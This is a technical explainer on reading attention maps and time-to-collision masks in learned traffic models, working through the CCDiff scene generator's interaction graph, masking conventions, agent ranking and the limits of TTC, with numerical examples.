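# Interpreting attention maps and time-to-collision masks to explain which agents influence one another in a learned traffic model

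## Learned traffic models, attention and what "influence" can mean

A learned traffic model is a neural network that produces the future motion of road users. Companies that develop self-driving cars use these models in the car, to forecast what the surrounding traffic will do, and in simulators, to generate the other drivers when they test the car's software. Researchers call the road users in a scene (cars, cyclists, pedestrians) agents. Because agents react to one another, a model has to combine information about several of them to produce the motion of any one. People who work with these models often want to know which agents mattered to which. They usually answer with a graph of the scene in which arrows connect the agents, with thicker arrows where the network's internal "attention" weights are larger. Sometimes they keep only the arrows between pairs on course for an early collision.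 What such a graph is evidence of depends on how the model works and on what it means to say that an agent mattered.

### Past tracks in, future paths out

The input is a short track of each agent's recent past, giving its positions at regular intervals and often its heading and speed. Most models also take in a map of lanes, crossings and stop signs. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field by Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), reports that the map improves accuracy by restricting predictions to plausible places.

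The model outputs a path for each target agent, the agent whose motion it is producing. The same past can lead to different futures, since a car in a lane marked for both straight on and left may do either. Many models therefore output several candidate paths, each with a probability. *MotionLM* (2023) explains that a model must give six weighted paths for every target in the forecasting challenge that Waymo, a driverless-car company, runs on its Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of recorded traffic.

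A common score for such a set is minADE, the minimum average displacement error. Take one candidate path, measure its distance from the path the agent really took at every time step, and average. Do the same for all K candidates and keep the smallest result:

minADE = min over k of (1/T) Σ_t ‖x̂_t(k) − x_t‖

Here T is the number of time steps, x̂_t(k) the position at step t on candidate path k, and x_t the true position. The result is in metres. The version in *WOMD-LiDAR* (2023) also averages over several agents. Suppose a car turned right. Five of the model's six candidate paths go straight on, and the sixth turns right and is 0.8 m from the true path on average. The minADE is 0.8 m, and the five wrong paths do not affect it. If a change to the input removes the right-turning path from the set, the score can jump by several metres although the other five paths have not moved. Scores from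 different datasets cannot be compared directly. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) points out that results on nuScenes, another public dataset, refer to a horizon of 6 seconds, while Waymo results average over several horizons.

A traffic model can predict paths in one shot or in a loop. In one-shot prediction, also called open loop, the network receives the recorded past and outputs the whole future without using any of that output as input. In closed loop, each step's output becomes part of the next step's input. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) sets the rules for a public closed-loop competition. A model receives a map and 1.1 seconds of history (11 snapshots) and must simulate up to 128 agents for 8 seconds in 80 steps. Before every step, it must process the whole scene again, including its own earlier output.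 An entry that computes all 80 steps from the history alone is invalid, however good its paths are.

This difference affects what "influence" can mean. Suppose a simulated van brakes two seconds into the run. In closed loop, the car behind it can respond at the next step, and the cyclist behind the car a little later. In one-shot prediction, the network gets no new input after it starts, so it must work out any coordination between the paths from what the agents were doing beforehand.

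Mistakes can also spread in closed loop. *Hi-FLoop* (Fan and Han, 2026) describes how a small early error in one agent's position can change which agents are near each other and who has right of way, and therefore how every other agent should respond. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (Yadav and Meisen, 2026) attributes much of the drift to training on recorded scenes, which never expose a model to the states that its own errors produce. Replaying recorded traffic avoids this problem, but the replayed cars keep to their recorded paths whatever the other cars do. Montali and colleagues judge that this makes real drivers look far more aggressive than they are.

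Some simulators generate more motion than they execute before replanning. Fan and Han's simulator generates one second of motion, executes the first half second, and replans, 16 times in an 8-second run. *Causal Composition Diffusion Model for Closed-loop Traffic Generation* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents CCDiff, which generates dangerous traffic scenes. CCDiff takes 3 seconds of history and produces the next 10 seconds, and in the main experiment it replans every half second.

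### One attention layer

The network represents each agent as a vector, a list of numbers that summarises its track. Attention mixes these vectors, and in many traffic models it is how information about one agent reaches another.

For a target agent i, the layer multiplies the agent's vector by a learned matrix to get a query, q_i. For every agent j in the scene it computes a key, k_j, and a value, v_j, with two other learned matrices. The dot product q_i · k_j serves as a score, and is large when long vectors point the same way. The layer divides each score by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, because raw scores tend to grow with d. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1:

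α_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

The layer's output for agent i is the sum of all the values, each in proportion to its share:

output_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

Suppose a scene contains a car (agent 1), a van (agent 2) and a parked car (agent 3), and the car is the target. If the three scores after division are 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The attention weights are then 0.67 for the car itself, 0.24 for the van and 0.09 for the parked car. Because the weights must sum to 1, removing the parked car raises the van's weight to 0.27, although the van's score is still 1.

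The weights for all agents form the attention map, a table in which rows are targets and columns are sources. Row i lists the weights that produce agent i's new vector, which sum to 1. Column j lists each target's weight on agent j, and these weights have no fixed sum. The table is not symmetric, so α_12, the car's weight on the van, can be large while α_21, the van's weight on the car, is close to zero. In a graph, the entry α_ij becomes an arrow from source j to target i.

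Not every paper follows this order. In CCDiff, Lin and colleagues define the graph with the source first, so that G_ij is an arrow from i to j, but then compute it with a formula whose first index is the target. A reader who confuses the two conventions will reverse every arrow.

A real network repeats the attention operation many times. Most attention layers have several heads, which run the operation in parallel. Each head has its own matrices and so its own map, and the layer joins the heads' outputs into one vector per agent. Each later layer works on the vectors from the layer before it, so from the second layer on, the column for the van refers to a vector that may already contain information about every other agent in the scene. A network with four layers of eight heads produces 32 maps in a single pass and 2,560 in a closed loop of 80 passes. A single map in a paper's figure is either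 one of these maps or a combination of them.

### Time-to-collision

The quantity that researchers use to prune these maps is much older than the networks. Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time until two agents would collide if both kept their present velocity. *HERMES* (2026), a paper on predicting conflicts at intersections, credits the measure to Hayward in 1972. For two cars in one lane it is the gap divided by the closing speed:

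TTC = gap / (speed of the car behind − speed of the car in front)

The gap runs from bumper to bumper. If the rear car travels at 15 m/s, the front car travels at 10 m/s and the gap is 20 m, the gap closes at 5 m/s and the TTC is 4 seconds. *HERMES* gives 1.5 to 2 seconds as the range analysts often treat as critical and regards values above 3 seconds as lower risk, so this pair is at lower risk for now.

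When the gap is steady or growing, the formula gives no useful value, so papers use different conventions. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) sets the TTC to infinity in that case, while *hia-gat* (2026), a model of conflict risk on freeways, computes it only for pairs that close at more than half a foot per second. A TTC mask keeps only the pairs of agents whose TTC is at or below a threshold. This calculation requires neither a neural network nor any knowledge of what the drivers can see or intend.

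### Three questions about one figure

*GContextFormer* (2025), a forecasting model with built-in attention plots, offers them as a way to see which neighbour drove a prediction. Lin and colleagues call their filtered attention map a "decision causal graph" and use it to rank agents by their importance for producing a dangerous scene. The word "influence" could describe either use, as well as how drivers on the road affect one another, but these are three different things.

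*Influence in the world* means that the real driver would have acted differently if the other agent had been absent or behaved differently. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan and colleagues, 2023) expresses it as the average distance between the target's path in the original scene and its path in the same scene without the other agent. Nobody can record the second path, since the same traffic never happens twice, so researchers rely on simulation or human judgement. For *CausalAgents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had five people mark the agents in each Waymo scene that affected the Waymo car's driving, and counted an agent as causal if any of the five had marked it. About a quarter of the causal agents were marked by only one person, so even this reference standard is uncertain in borderline cases.

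Whether one agent influences another also depends on how far back one follows a chain of events. Suppose the first car in a queue of six brakes, and a few seconds later so does the last. Roelofs and colleagues expected their labellers to mark only the car directly in front as influencing the last one. Under Rahimi and colleagues' definition, the car at the head of the queue also counts, as an indirect cause.

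*Influence in the model* means that the model's output for the target changes when the other agent's input changes. Anyone who has the model can check this, most simply by deleting the agent and running the model again. A change in the output shows influence in the model even where the model is wrong about traffic. In one scene, Roelofs and colleagues deleted only agents that no labeller had marked, and the right turn the car actually made was no longer among the model's candidate paths.

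*Importance for a goal* depends on what the designer wants from the scene. CCDiff ranks agents to steer a few of them towards a collision and leave the rest to drive normally. An agent can rank high because of what the designer could make it do, even if no other agents are reacting to it now.

The three can differ even at an ordinary junction. A car approaches a green light, some way behind a van travelling at the same speed. Another car waits at a red light on the side street, and parked cars line the kerb.

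In the real world, the van influences the driver behind it, who is keeping a distance and would brake if the van braked. The car at the red light has little or no effect on that driver. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly this case, two drivers on different arms of a junction with signals, as its example of road users who usually do not influence each other.

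In the model, the parked cars may have the most influence. Suppose that traffic in the training data was slower on streets lined with parked cars. Deleting the parked cars then raises the predicted speed, while deleting the van changes little, because the target's own steady track already provides most of the information the network uses. For someone who wants to cause a collision, the obvious candidate is the car at the red light, which only has to pull out.

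An attention map has one entry in the target's row for each of these agents, so it gives only one ranking of them. That ranking cannot put the van, the parked cars and the waiting car all first.

The right ranking depends on who is asking. An engineer whose model has predicted a hard stop for no visible reason wants to find the input that produced the prediction. That is a question about the model. The real driver's reasons matter only later, when the engineer decides whether the model's dependence on that input is a fault.

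A safety reviewer needs the model to match real traffic. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. The rules use what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls a safety-case approach, in which the manufacturer must demonstrate that its system poses no unreasonable risk. Virtual testing tools are admissible only if they meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). If the simulated drivers in such a tool slow down for parked cars and ignore the van ahead, a good result in simulation is poor evidence that the system is safe on real roads.

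People who design test scenarios want crashes and near misses, which are rare in public recordings. A generator such as CCDiff therefore has to produce them, and it has to choose which agents to steer. When Lin and colleagues increased the number of steered agents from two to everyone in the scene, CCDiff's collision score rose from 0.33 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its realism score fell from 0.97 to 0.76. Because steering more agents makes the scene less realistic, choosing the first few well is important. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether those agents influenced anyone in the original recording.

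## Computing an interaction graph from a TTC mask and an attention map

CCDiff (Lin et al., CVPR 2025) chooses which agents to steer using a graph built from a TTC mask and an attention map. The calculation is a few lines of algebra, but several of those lines can be read in more than one way, and different readings can give different graphs for the same scene.

### What the graph does in a diffusion model

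CCDiff is a diffusion model, a network that generates data by removing noise in small steps. In training, Lin and colleagues take a recorded scene τ(0), which holds the states and actions of all the agents, and mix it with random noise ε:

τ(k) = √ᾱ_k τ(0) + √(1 − ᾱ_k) ε

The number ᾱ_k falls from almost 1 towards 0 as the step number k rises, so almost none of the scene remains at the last step. The network receives the noisy scene, the road map, the step number and the graph, and learns to output the original actions. To generate a new scene, the model starts from pure noise and works backwards. A fixed formula for vehicle motion turns the actions into positions and speeds at each step. According to the supplement to *CCDiff*, the model takes 100 denoising steps to produce a 5.2-second plan.

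The graph limits what information goes into each agent's action. For a given agent, the network makes one prediction from the agent's own history and another from the histories of its "parents", the agents with an arrow to it. It then combines them. In simplified form:

combined = (1 − w) × own-history prediction + w × graph prediction

Lin and colleagues let w range from 1 to just under 2. At w = 1 the result is the graph prediction, and larger values exaggerate the difference that the parents make. For example, if the prediction from a car's own history is constant speed and the graph prediction is braking at 2 m/s², the combined prediction at w = 1.5 is braking at 3 m/s².

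The paper's pseudocode reverses the weights, putting (1 − ω) on the graph prediction and ω on the other. If ω were also 1.5, the same car would accelerate at 1 m/s². The two versions agree only if ω = 1 − w, so anyone who reimplements the method has to check this. To train one network to make both predictions, Lin and colleagues sometimes replace the graph with an identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each agent's action then depends only on its own past.

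CCDiff also uses the graph to select which agents to steer. At every denoising step, it nudges their actions to make a collision more likely. These nudges can push agents away from ordinary driving, which Lin and colleagues blame for much of the poor realism of generated crashes. They therefore want to steer agents that can cause danger while still driving plausibly.

### From tracks to attention weights

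The network first encodes each agent's history, 31 snapshots taken a tenth of a second apart, as a vector. It makes a further vector for every pair of agents from their relative position, relative velocity, distance and TTC. An attention layer then mixes information across agents. Its query comes from the target's own vector, and its key comes from the other agent's vector joined to the vector for the pair:

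query_i = W_q φ_ego(s_i)

key_ij = W_k [φ_ego(s_j), φ_others(s_i→j)]

In these formulas, s_i is the history of agent i, φ_ego and φ_others are the two encoders, and W_q and W_k are learned matrices. Because each key in CCDiff includes the relation between the two agents, a van has one key for the car behind it and another for the cyclist beside it, whereas in a plain attention layer it would have one key for all targets. The values use the same joined vectors.

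TTC is therefore part of the attention layer's input before any masking. If short TTCs helped to predict motion in the training data, the attention weights can already reflect that. The mask then applies TTC again, with a cut-off that the researchers choose by hand. When a pair has a long TTC and a large attention weight, the mask overrides a weight that the layer computed with the TTC available to it.

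### The mask and the product

With C_ttc as the threshold, the entries of the TTC mask are:

M_ij = 1 if TTC_ij ≤ C_ttc, otherwise 0

The supplement to *CCDiff* gives a threshold of 3.0 seconds. The graph is the mask multiplied, entry by entry, by the attention map:

G_ij = M_ij · α_ij

Lin and colleagues also mention trimming each agent's connections to a neighbourhood. The supplement's settings include a distance threshold of 50 m, which may serve that purpose.

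Softmax never produces an exact zero, so an attention map without a mask connects every agent to every other, however weakly. In the formula for G, the mask therefore accounts for every missing arrow, and the attention layer determines only the strength of the rest. The formal statement of the method includes a term for the number of arrows, which would let training influence how sparse the graph is, but the training loss in the pseudocode omits it. Lin and colleagues write that in practice they can control sparsity by tuning the TTC threshold, so a graph with few arrows does not show that the network found few interactions.

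This example works through one row, for a target car that is 21 m from a junction and travels at 10 m/s. Car 2 approaches on the side street at the same speed and distance, so the two would collide in 2.1 seconds. Car 3 drives ahead of the target at 10 m/s, so the gap stays the same and the TTC is infinite. Car 4 is parked beside the lane, clear of the target's path. Suppose that the attention layer gives the weights in the third column and that the mask always keeps an agent's link to itself.

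| Agent | TTC | Attention weight | Mask | Masked after softmax | Masked before softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target itself | none | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Car 2, crossing | 2.1 s | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Car 3, leading | infinite | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car 4, parked | infinite | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fifth column follows the published formula: compute the softmax over all four agents, then multiply by the mask. The last column follows the other common practice, in which programmers remove the masked agents' scores before the softmax, so that it divides the whole weight among the agents that are left. If e_ij is the score before the softmax, the result is

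α′_ij = M_ij exp(e_ij) / Σ_m M_im exp(e_im) = M_ij α_ij / Σ_m M_im α_im

The second step divides the numerator and denominator by the sum of the exponentials over all agents. Masking before the softmax therefore gives the same result as masking afterwards and rescaling the row to sum to 1. In the example, dividing 0.30 and 0.25 by their sum, 0.55, gives 0.55 and 0.45.

Both methods remove the leading car, although it had the largest weight of the three surrounding cars, and both leave the remaining entries in the row in the same ratio. Masking after the softmax gives a row that sums to 0.55, which shows that 45% of the attention went to agents the mask removed. Masking before the softmax loses this information because the row always sums to 1.

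The methods also differ in whether a masked agent can affect the remaining entries. Suppose we remove the masked leading car and the other agents' scores stay the same. With masking after the softmax, car 2's entry rises from 0.25 to 0.38 because the leader's score is no longer in the denominator. The leader therefore affected the thickness of car 2's arrow, even though it had no arrow to the target itself. With masking before the softmax, car 2's entry stays at 0.45.

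### Ranking the agents

To choose which agents to steer, Lin and colleagues start by considering two directions in which each agent's actions could change, one that makes its driving more typical of the data and one that makes the scene more dangerous. They want agents for which the two directions agree, so that the inner product of the two gradients is large. To automate the ranking, they replace this criterion with a search for cliques in the graph, which are groups of agents in which every member is connected to every other.

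The supplement to *CCDiff* gives the search as pseudocode:

1. Start a group that contains only agent i, with a score of zero.
2. Go through the other agents one by one. If agent j has a connection to every agent already in the group, add the weights of those connections to the score and put j in the group.
3. Repeat this for every starting agent, sort the results, and keep the top k.

The pseudocode differs slightly from the main text, which describes sorting agents by how often they occur in cliques. The pseudocode adds up weights instead, so an agent with one strong connection can outrank an agent with several weak ones.

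In the four-car scene, only the target and car 2 are connected. Suppose car 2's attention weights are 0.55 on itself, 0.40 on the target, 0.03 on the leading car and 0.02 on the parked car. If the rows of the graph are targets, as in the formula for G, the search gives the target car a score of 0.40, which is car 2's weight on it. Car 2 gets 0.25, the target's weight on car 2, and the other two cars get zero. For a designer who wants to steer a single agent, the search would return the target car.

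Masking before the softmax changes the scores to 0.42 for the target car and 0.45 for car 2, so the designer would get car 2 instead. Where the mask is applied never changes the order of the unmasked agents within a row, but it can change the overall ranking, because the search compares weights from different rows and rescaling raises some rows more than others.

The order of the indices matters for the same reason. If the ranking code follows CCDiff's formal definition, which puts the source first, rather than the formula, the scores of 0.40 and 0.25 swap. The search then favours agents that give large weights to others instead of agents that receive them.

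Another weakness is that the search is greedy and never removes an agent from a group. Suppose car A is on course to hit both car B and car C, while B and C have no conflict. Let B's weight on A be 0.10, C's weight on A 0.50, A's weight on B 0.20, and A's weight on C 0.30. Starting from A, if the search reaches B first, it adds B and must then reject C, which has no connection to B. A's score is 0.10, B's is 0.20 and C's is 0.30, so the two steered cars are C and B, and A is left out even though it is the only car in conflict with both of the others. If the search reaches C first, A's score is 0.50 and the steered cars are A and C. The pseudocode does not fix the order, and an implementation that follows the agents' identification numbers would make the result depend on arbitrary labels. Searching for the heaviest clique around each agent would avoid this.

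In the supplement's results, the danger gradient opposed the realism gradient for 4.8% of agents in CCDiff, compared with 9.1% in CTG, an earlier diffusion model for traffic. This is some evidence that CCDiff as a whole reduces the conflict between the two gradients, as intended. But the models differ in more than their choice of agents, so the difference can't be attributed to the clique search in particular.

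### The published figure, panel by panel

The supplement illustrates the calculation with one scene at an intersection. The first panel shows the numbered cars from above. Car 7 is changing lanes and coming into conflict with car 5. The numbers 5, 7 and 13 also appear in the opening figure of the main paper, where car 13 turns left across traffic, and car 7 changes lanes in response and then gets in the way of car 5.

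The second panel shows the TTC mask and the third shows the attention map, each a square table with one row and one column per agent. A multiplication sign joins them, and an arrow labeled "thres" leads to the fourth panel, the decision causal graph. This graph has off-diagonal entries between agents 5 and 7, which Lin and colleagues identify as the interaction that the lane change creates.

Such an entry can appear in the fourth panel only if the mask has a one for that pair, so the interaction is already visible in the second panel, before attention is applied. Comparing the two panels shows what attention, the learned part of the model, contributes. If the same cells are filled in both, attention has changed only the shading. If a cell is filled in the second panel but not in the fourth, a low attention weight removed it.

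Only the step labelled "thres" can remove the cells, and the formula for G has no counterpart to it. The step presumably sets small products to zero. Some such step is necessary because the formula gives values such as 0.25, while in the formal definition an arrow is either present or absent. The threshold may be C_ρ, which the pseudocode lists as an input but never uses, though the supplement's list of settings gives no number for it. In the four-car example, a threshold of 0.3 would delete the arrow from car 2 if masking comes after the softmax (0.25) but keep it if masking comes before (0.45). Whether an arrow appears in the figure can therefore depend on a choice that the figure doesn't show.

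### What to settle before trusting such a figure

The published equations leave several settings open, and most of them affect how a similar figure from any other model should be read.

- **Which index is the target.** The definition and the formula in CCDiff disagree, as the ranking example showed. The unmasked attention map offers a quick check: if the numbers along each row sum to 1, the rows are targets.
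- **Where the mask acts.** The formula and the pseudocode both multiply after the softmax. But Lin and colleagues call M a "memory mask", and in PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, the argument with that name acts before the softmax. The network could mask one way and the figure the other. If a row of the final graph sums to less than 1 before any small entries are cut, the figure masks after the softmax.
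- **Which head and layer.** The settings list 16 heads and 2 layers, and Lin and colleagues do not say which head or combination of heads the figure shows. The second layer matters for missing arrows too. If the leading car had a connection to car 2, its track could reach the target through car 2 even though the graph has no arrow from the leader to the target.
- **What happens on the diagonal.** An agent has no time-to-collision with itself, so someone has to decide whether the mask keeps the diagonal. The four-car table kept it. If the mask removed it, car 2 would be the only entry left in the target's row, at 0.25 with masking after the softmax and 1.00 with masking before. The parked car's row would be empty, and masking before the softmax would then divide zero by zero.
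- **Which moment in the scene.** If both cars keep their speed, the TTC between the target and car 2 was 3.1 seconds one second earlier. At that time the graph had no arrow between them, whatever the attention weight.
- **Which denoising step.** CCDiff recomputes the graph at every one of the 100 steps. A 10-second scene with a new plan every half second therefore involves 2,000 graphs.

The denoising step matters. Lin and colleagues label the input as a noisy history in their diagram of the network. If the code computes TTC from those noisy positions, the mask at early steps removes pairs more or less at random. If it uses the clean history, the mask is the same at all 100 steps of a plan and only the attention weights vary. A figure from the last step would look much the same in either case, so readers cannot tell from it which mask the ranking relied on at the start of denoising.

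According to the pseudocode, the attention map comes from the pass that makes the own-history prediction, in which agents are supposed to ignore one another. But if the identity matrix acted before the softmax in that pass, every agent would attend only to itself, and the graph would have no arrows between agents. The weights must therefore come from a point before the identity matrix acts, or from a pass that does not use it. In both cases, they differ from the weights the network uses when it later predicts actions with the graph in place.

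Readers can resolve these points by checking the public code in HenryLHH's *CCDiff*, the method's GitHub repository. The README doesn't settle them, but according to it, the scene encoder, which contains the attention layers, is in the folder "ccdiff/models", and the code for masked steering is in "ccdiff/utils".

### Does the ranking use attention at all?

The README also makes it unclear how the agents are ranked. Its "Causal Discovery" section gives two commands, the first to extract files of distances and TTCs and the second to run a script called "causal_ranker.py". No command extracts attention weights. The repository's data folder holds "data for key agents detection", which suggests that at least part of the selection happens before the model runs. The pseudocode, by contrast, re-ranks the agents at every denoising step using the current attention map.

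The README alone does not rule out a role for attention, because the script might still load a trained model and read its attention weights. But if the script reads only the extracted files, the agents that CCDiff steered in the experiments were chosen by distance and TTC. The attention map would then help determine each agent's action, but not which agents to steer. What the script reads is therefore the first thing to check in the code for anyone who wants to use the published figure to explain that choice.

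*CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from another research group on a later generator of dangerous scenes, lists CCDiff's agent selection as "Manual/TTC-based", which fits the doubt. The group also tested how much the selection matters by keeping the diffusion model and the steering method fixed and changing only the rule for picking the agent to steer towards the test vehicle. The test vehicle and the chosen agent collided in 8.0% of cases with the TTC-based rule, 9.5% with a distance-based rule, 10.0% with a random choice and 11.0% with the group's own rule.

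This is weak evidence that TTC is worse than chance. The evaluation uses 100 scenes and averages over two time horizons, so the gap between 8.0% and 10.0% amounts to about two scenes at each horizon. The test is also narrower than the task CCDiff's ranking was built for. It counts only collisions between the test vehicle and one selected agent, while Lin and colleagues steer several agents and count a collision between any two. Still, the result does not support the idea that a short TTC is enough to identify the best agent to steer.

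The rule that won that test is partly a TTC rule. For vehicles on crossing paths, Jing and colleagues divide the relative speed by the difference in arrival times plus half a second, so an agent scores high if it would reach the crossing point at nearly the same time as the test vehicle. For vehicles in the same lane, they divide the closing speed by the smallest distance between them, which is close to the reciprocal of TTC. A lead car travelling at the same speed as the car behind it has a closing speed of zero, so it scores zero under their rule as well.

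## What a TTC mask catches and misses

A TTC mask leaves out a lead car that matches the target's speed because TTC is calculated as if nobody will react. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) quotes a standard definition of a traffic conflict, in which road users come so close that they risk a collision "if their movements remain unchanged". Influence, by contrast, means that one driver's movements change because of the other. Collision risk and influence often occur together, since drivers tend to react when a collision is coming, but a TTC mask goes wrong when only one is present.

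### Time-to-collision in two dimensions

The one-lane formula covers only a car that is catching up with the car in front. For cars that cross or change lanes, the calculation needs both directions of the road surface. Let p be the position of one agent relative to the other, and u its relative velocity. If both agents keep their speed and heading, their relative position after t seconds is p + ut. Suppose for simplicity that the agents are circles and that R is the sum of their radii. TTC is then the smallest t ≥ 0 for which

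‖p + ut‖ ≤ R

and it is infinite if no such t exists.

Real vehicles are closer to rectangles. *Analysis of lane-change conflict between cars and trucks at merging section* (2022) computes the TTC for rectangles by holding one vehicle still and moving the other at the relative velocity. The first contact always involves a corner of at least one vehicle, so we only need to find how far each corner can travel before it meets a side of the other vehicle. The TTC is the shortest of these distances divided by the relative speed.

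Other formulas treat the two directions separately. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues, 2025) describes one that finds when the gap along the road will close and checks whether the cars will overlap sideways at that moment. It then does the same for the sideways gap and takes the smaller of the valid times. Suppose a car is 1.5 m behind a car in the next lane and 2 m/s faster, while the other car drifts towards it at 1 m/s across a side gap of 1.7 m. The front of the faster car draws level with the other's rear bumper after 0.75 seconds, but the cars are still 0.95 m apart sideways. The side gap closes after 1.7 seconds, when the cars overlap by 1.9 m along the road, so the formula gives a TTC of 1.7 seconds for a sideswipe.

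That formula assumes that both vehicles point the same way. Behera and colleagues removed this assumption and extended the measure to lorries with trailers. In 30 simulated scenarios, their version identified 14 of 15 sideswipes, while the existing formula identified 7. Two masks with the same threshold can therefore keep different pairs if they calculate TTC differently. CCDiff's equations show TTC only as a function of the pair's relative features, without a formula. CCDiff is very unlikely to use the one-lane version, because its mask links cars whose paths cross.

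All these versions assume constant velocity, which quickly becomes inaccurate. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI2-Active Safety*, measured the resulting position error in recorded motorway traffic. On a dataset from California, the root-mean-square error was 0.55 m after one second, 2.38 m after three and 4.90 m after five. It was much smaller on a German dataset, at 0.56 m after 30 frames. Most cars are less than 2 m wide, so an error of 2.38 m at CCDiff's three-second threshold can turn a near miss into a predicted collision, or the reverse.

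### Conflicts that a distance rule overlooks

The simplest alternative to a TTC mask links all agents within some radius, but danger depends on motion as well as distance. Two cars that approach a crossing at right angles, each at 10 m/s, are still 42 m apart three seconds before they collide. Cars side by side in a traffic jam may be 1 m apart and in no danger. A radius large enough to link the first pair will also link most of the cars in the jam.

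The supplement to *CCDiff* compares the TTC mask with a distance mask in seven scenes. In an unprotected left turn, only the TTC mask links agents 11 and 14, the two cars in conflict. The same is true of agents 3 and 0 in a cut-in, where agent 3 moves suddenly from the left lane into agent 0's path. Both masks link the main pair when one car fails to yield to cross traffic (agents 0 and 6) and when two cars touch in neighbouring left-turn lanes (agents 1 and 11). Both also work in an emergency stop, where agent 0 brakes behind agent 9 and agent 8 runs into agent 0. In a merge, the TTC mask has fewer links than the distance mask but still links the pair that collides.

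The comparison depends on the radius of the distance mask. Two cars about to collide in a cut-in are normally much closer than the 50 m in the supplement's settings, so the mask probably used a shorter radius or another rule, such as a fixed number of neighbours. A larger radius would have caught both missed pairs but added many more links. The scenes are therefore better evidence that TTC can pick out a conflict with few links than that distance cannot find it. Lin and colleagues also chose the scenes to illustrate their method, and all of them involve collisions, for which TTC is well suited.

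In the seventh scene, a chain-reaction crash, cars 7 and 8 run into car 5, which has stopped to wait for car 2 to turn. According to the supplement, the TTC graph captures the indirect interaction between car 2 and the cars at the back, which distance graphs miss. But the TTC calculation for a pair ignores every other agent, so a link between cars 2 and 7 means that they would collide if nothing stood between them. The same link would appear if car 5 were absent and the interaction were direct.

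### Drivers who have reacted already

Following another car at a steady speed is one of the most common interactions in traffic. A TTC mask leaves it out at any threshold, even though the driver behind would brake if the car in front did.

Suppose two cars travel at 15 m/s with a gap of 12 m, and the leader starts to brake at 4 m/s². If the follower keeps going, then after t seconds the closing speed is 4t and the gap is 12 − 2t², so

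TTC = (12 − 2t²) / 4t

Setting this equal to 3 gives t² + 6t − 6 = 0, whose positive solution is t = √15 − 3, or about 0.87 seconds. A mask with CCDiff's threshold therefore has no arrow between the cars for the first 0.87 seconds of braking. The cars collide after 2.45 seconds, so the arrow appears more than a third of the way from the start of braking to the collision.

Now suppose the follower is alert, brakes at 6 m/s² from 0.8 seconds onwards, and eases off once the speeds match. At 0.8 seconds the gap is 10.72 m and the closing speed is 3.2 m/s, which gives a TTC of 3.35 seconds. From then on the TTC rises, because the follower is slowing down faster than the leader. The speeds match at 2.4 seconds, with 8.2 m between the cars. The TTC never drops to 3 seconds, so the mask never has an arrow. It therefore misses the alert driver's strong response to the leader, although it gives an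 arrow to the inattentive driver, who did not respond at all.

The same thing happens at junctions. In the earlier four-car scene, the target and car 2 were both 21 m from the area where their paths meet and travelling at 10 m/s, so the mask linked them. If one driver had slowed to 6 m/s to yield, that car would need 3.5 seconds to reach the area, and the other would clear it after about 2.75 seconds. The cars would no longer meet at those speeds, so the TTC would be infinite and the arrow would disappear. The mask would leave out the other car because the driver had slowed down for it.

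Assuming constant acceleration instead of constant speed helps in some of these cases. Behera and colleagues call this variant modified TTC. In the braking example, modified TTC is 2.45 seconds as soon as the leader brakes, so the arrow appears at once. For the alert follower, the arrow lasts until 0.8 seconds, when the follower's own braking removes the predicted collision. Modified TTC still gives no arrow during steady following.

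### One value for two drivers

TTC also cannot show which agent influences the other. Swapping the two agents in the formula above flips the signs of p and u but leaves ‖p + ut‖ unchanged, so mask entries M_ij and M_ji are equal. When a car brakes for a pedestrian who has not noticed it, the mask links each to the other, although only the driver has reacted.

A designer can add a direction to the mask by convention, for instance by keeping the link only in the row of the car behind. With standard TTC and no such convention, any direction in CCDiff's graph has to come from the attention map, because the mask can show at most that two agents are on course to collide.

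Some models infer the direction of influence from the order in which agents arrive. *Enhancing Interaction Modeling with Agent Selection and Physical Coefficient for Trajectory Prediction* (Huang, Ye et al., 2024) describes an earlier model, M2I, which finds where two agents' recorded paths come closest and labels the first to get there as the influencer and the other as the reactor. This method needs the agents' true future paths, so the labels are available only in training. Arriving first is also an imperfect sign of influence, because a driver who hurries through a junction to get ahead of another car arrives first but is the one reacting.

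### Choosing the threshold

The threshold determines when an arrow appears and, if the driver reacts, how long it lasts. The table shows this for the braking example, with times measured from when the leader starts to brake.

| TTC threshold | Arrow if the follower does not react | Arrow if the follower brakes at 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | from 1.16 s until the crash | never |
| 3 s | from 0.87 s until the crash | never |
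| 4 s | from 0.69 s until the crash | 0.69 to 1.20 s |
| 5 s | from 0.57 s until the crash | 0.57 to 1.50 s |

At 4 seconds, the alert follower's arrow lasts half a second. A figure drawn two seconds after the leader braked would not show it, although the follower is still braking. Finding such reactions requires looking at the mask over time, because a single frame can easily fall outside that half second.

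A higher threshold also adds pairs that have little to do with one another. The mask keeps a pair of cars in the same lane if their closing speed is at least the gap between them divided by the threshold. With a 3-second threshold, cars 12 m apart must be closing at 4 m/s or more, but cars 2 m apart in a queue need to be closing at only 0.67 m/s. Small errors in measured speed can therefore switch arrows on and off in slow, dense traffic. *HERMES* warns that detection errors, jitter in measured positions and mistaken identities pass directly into measures of this kind.

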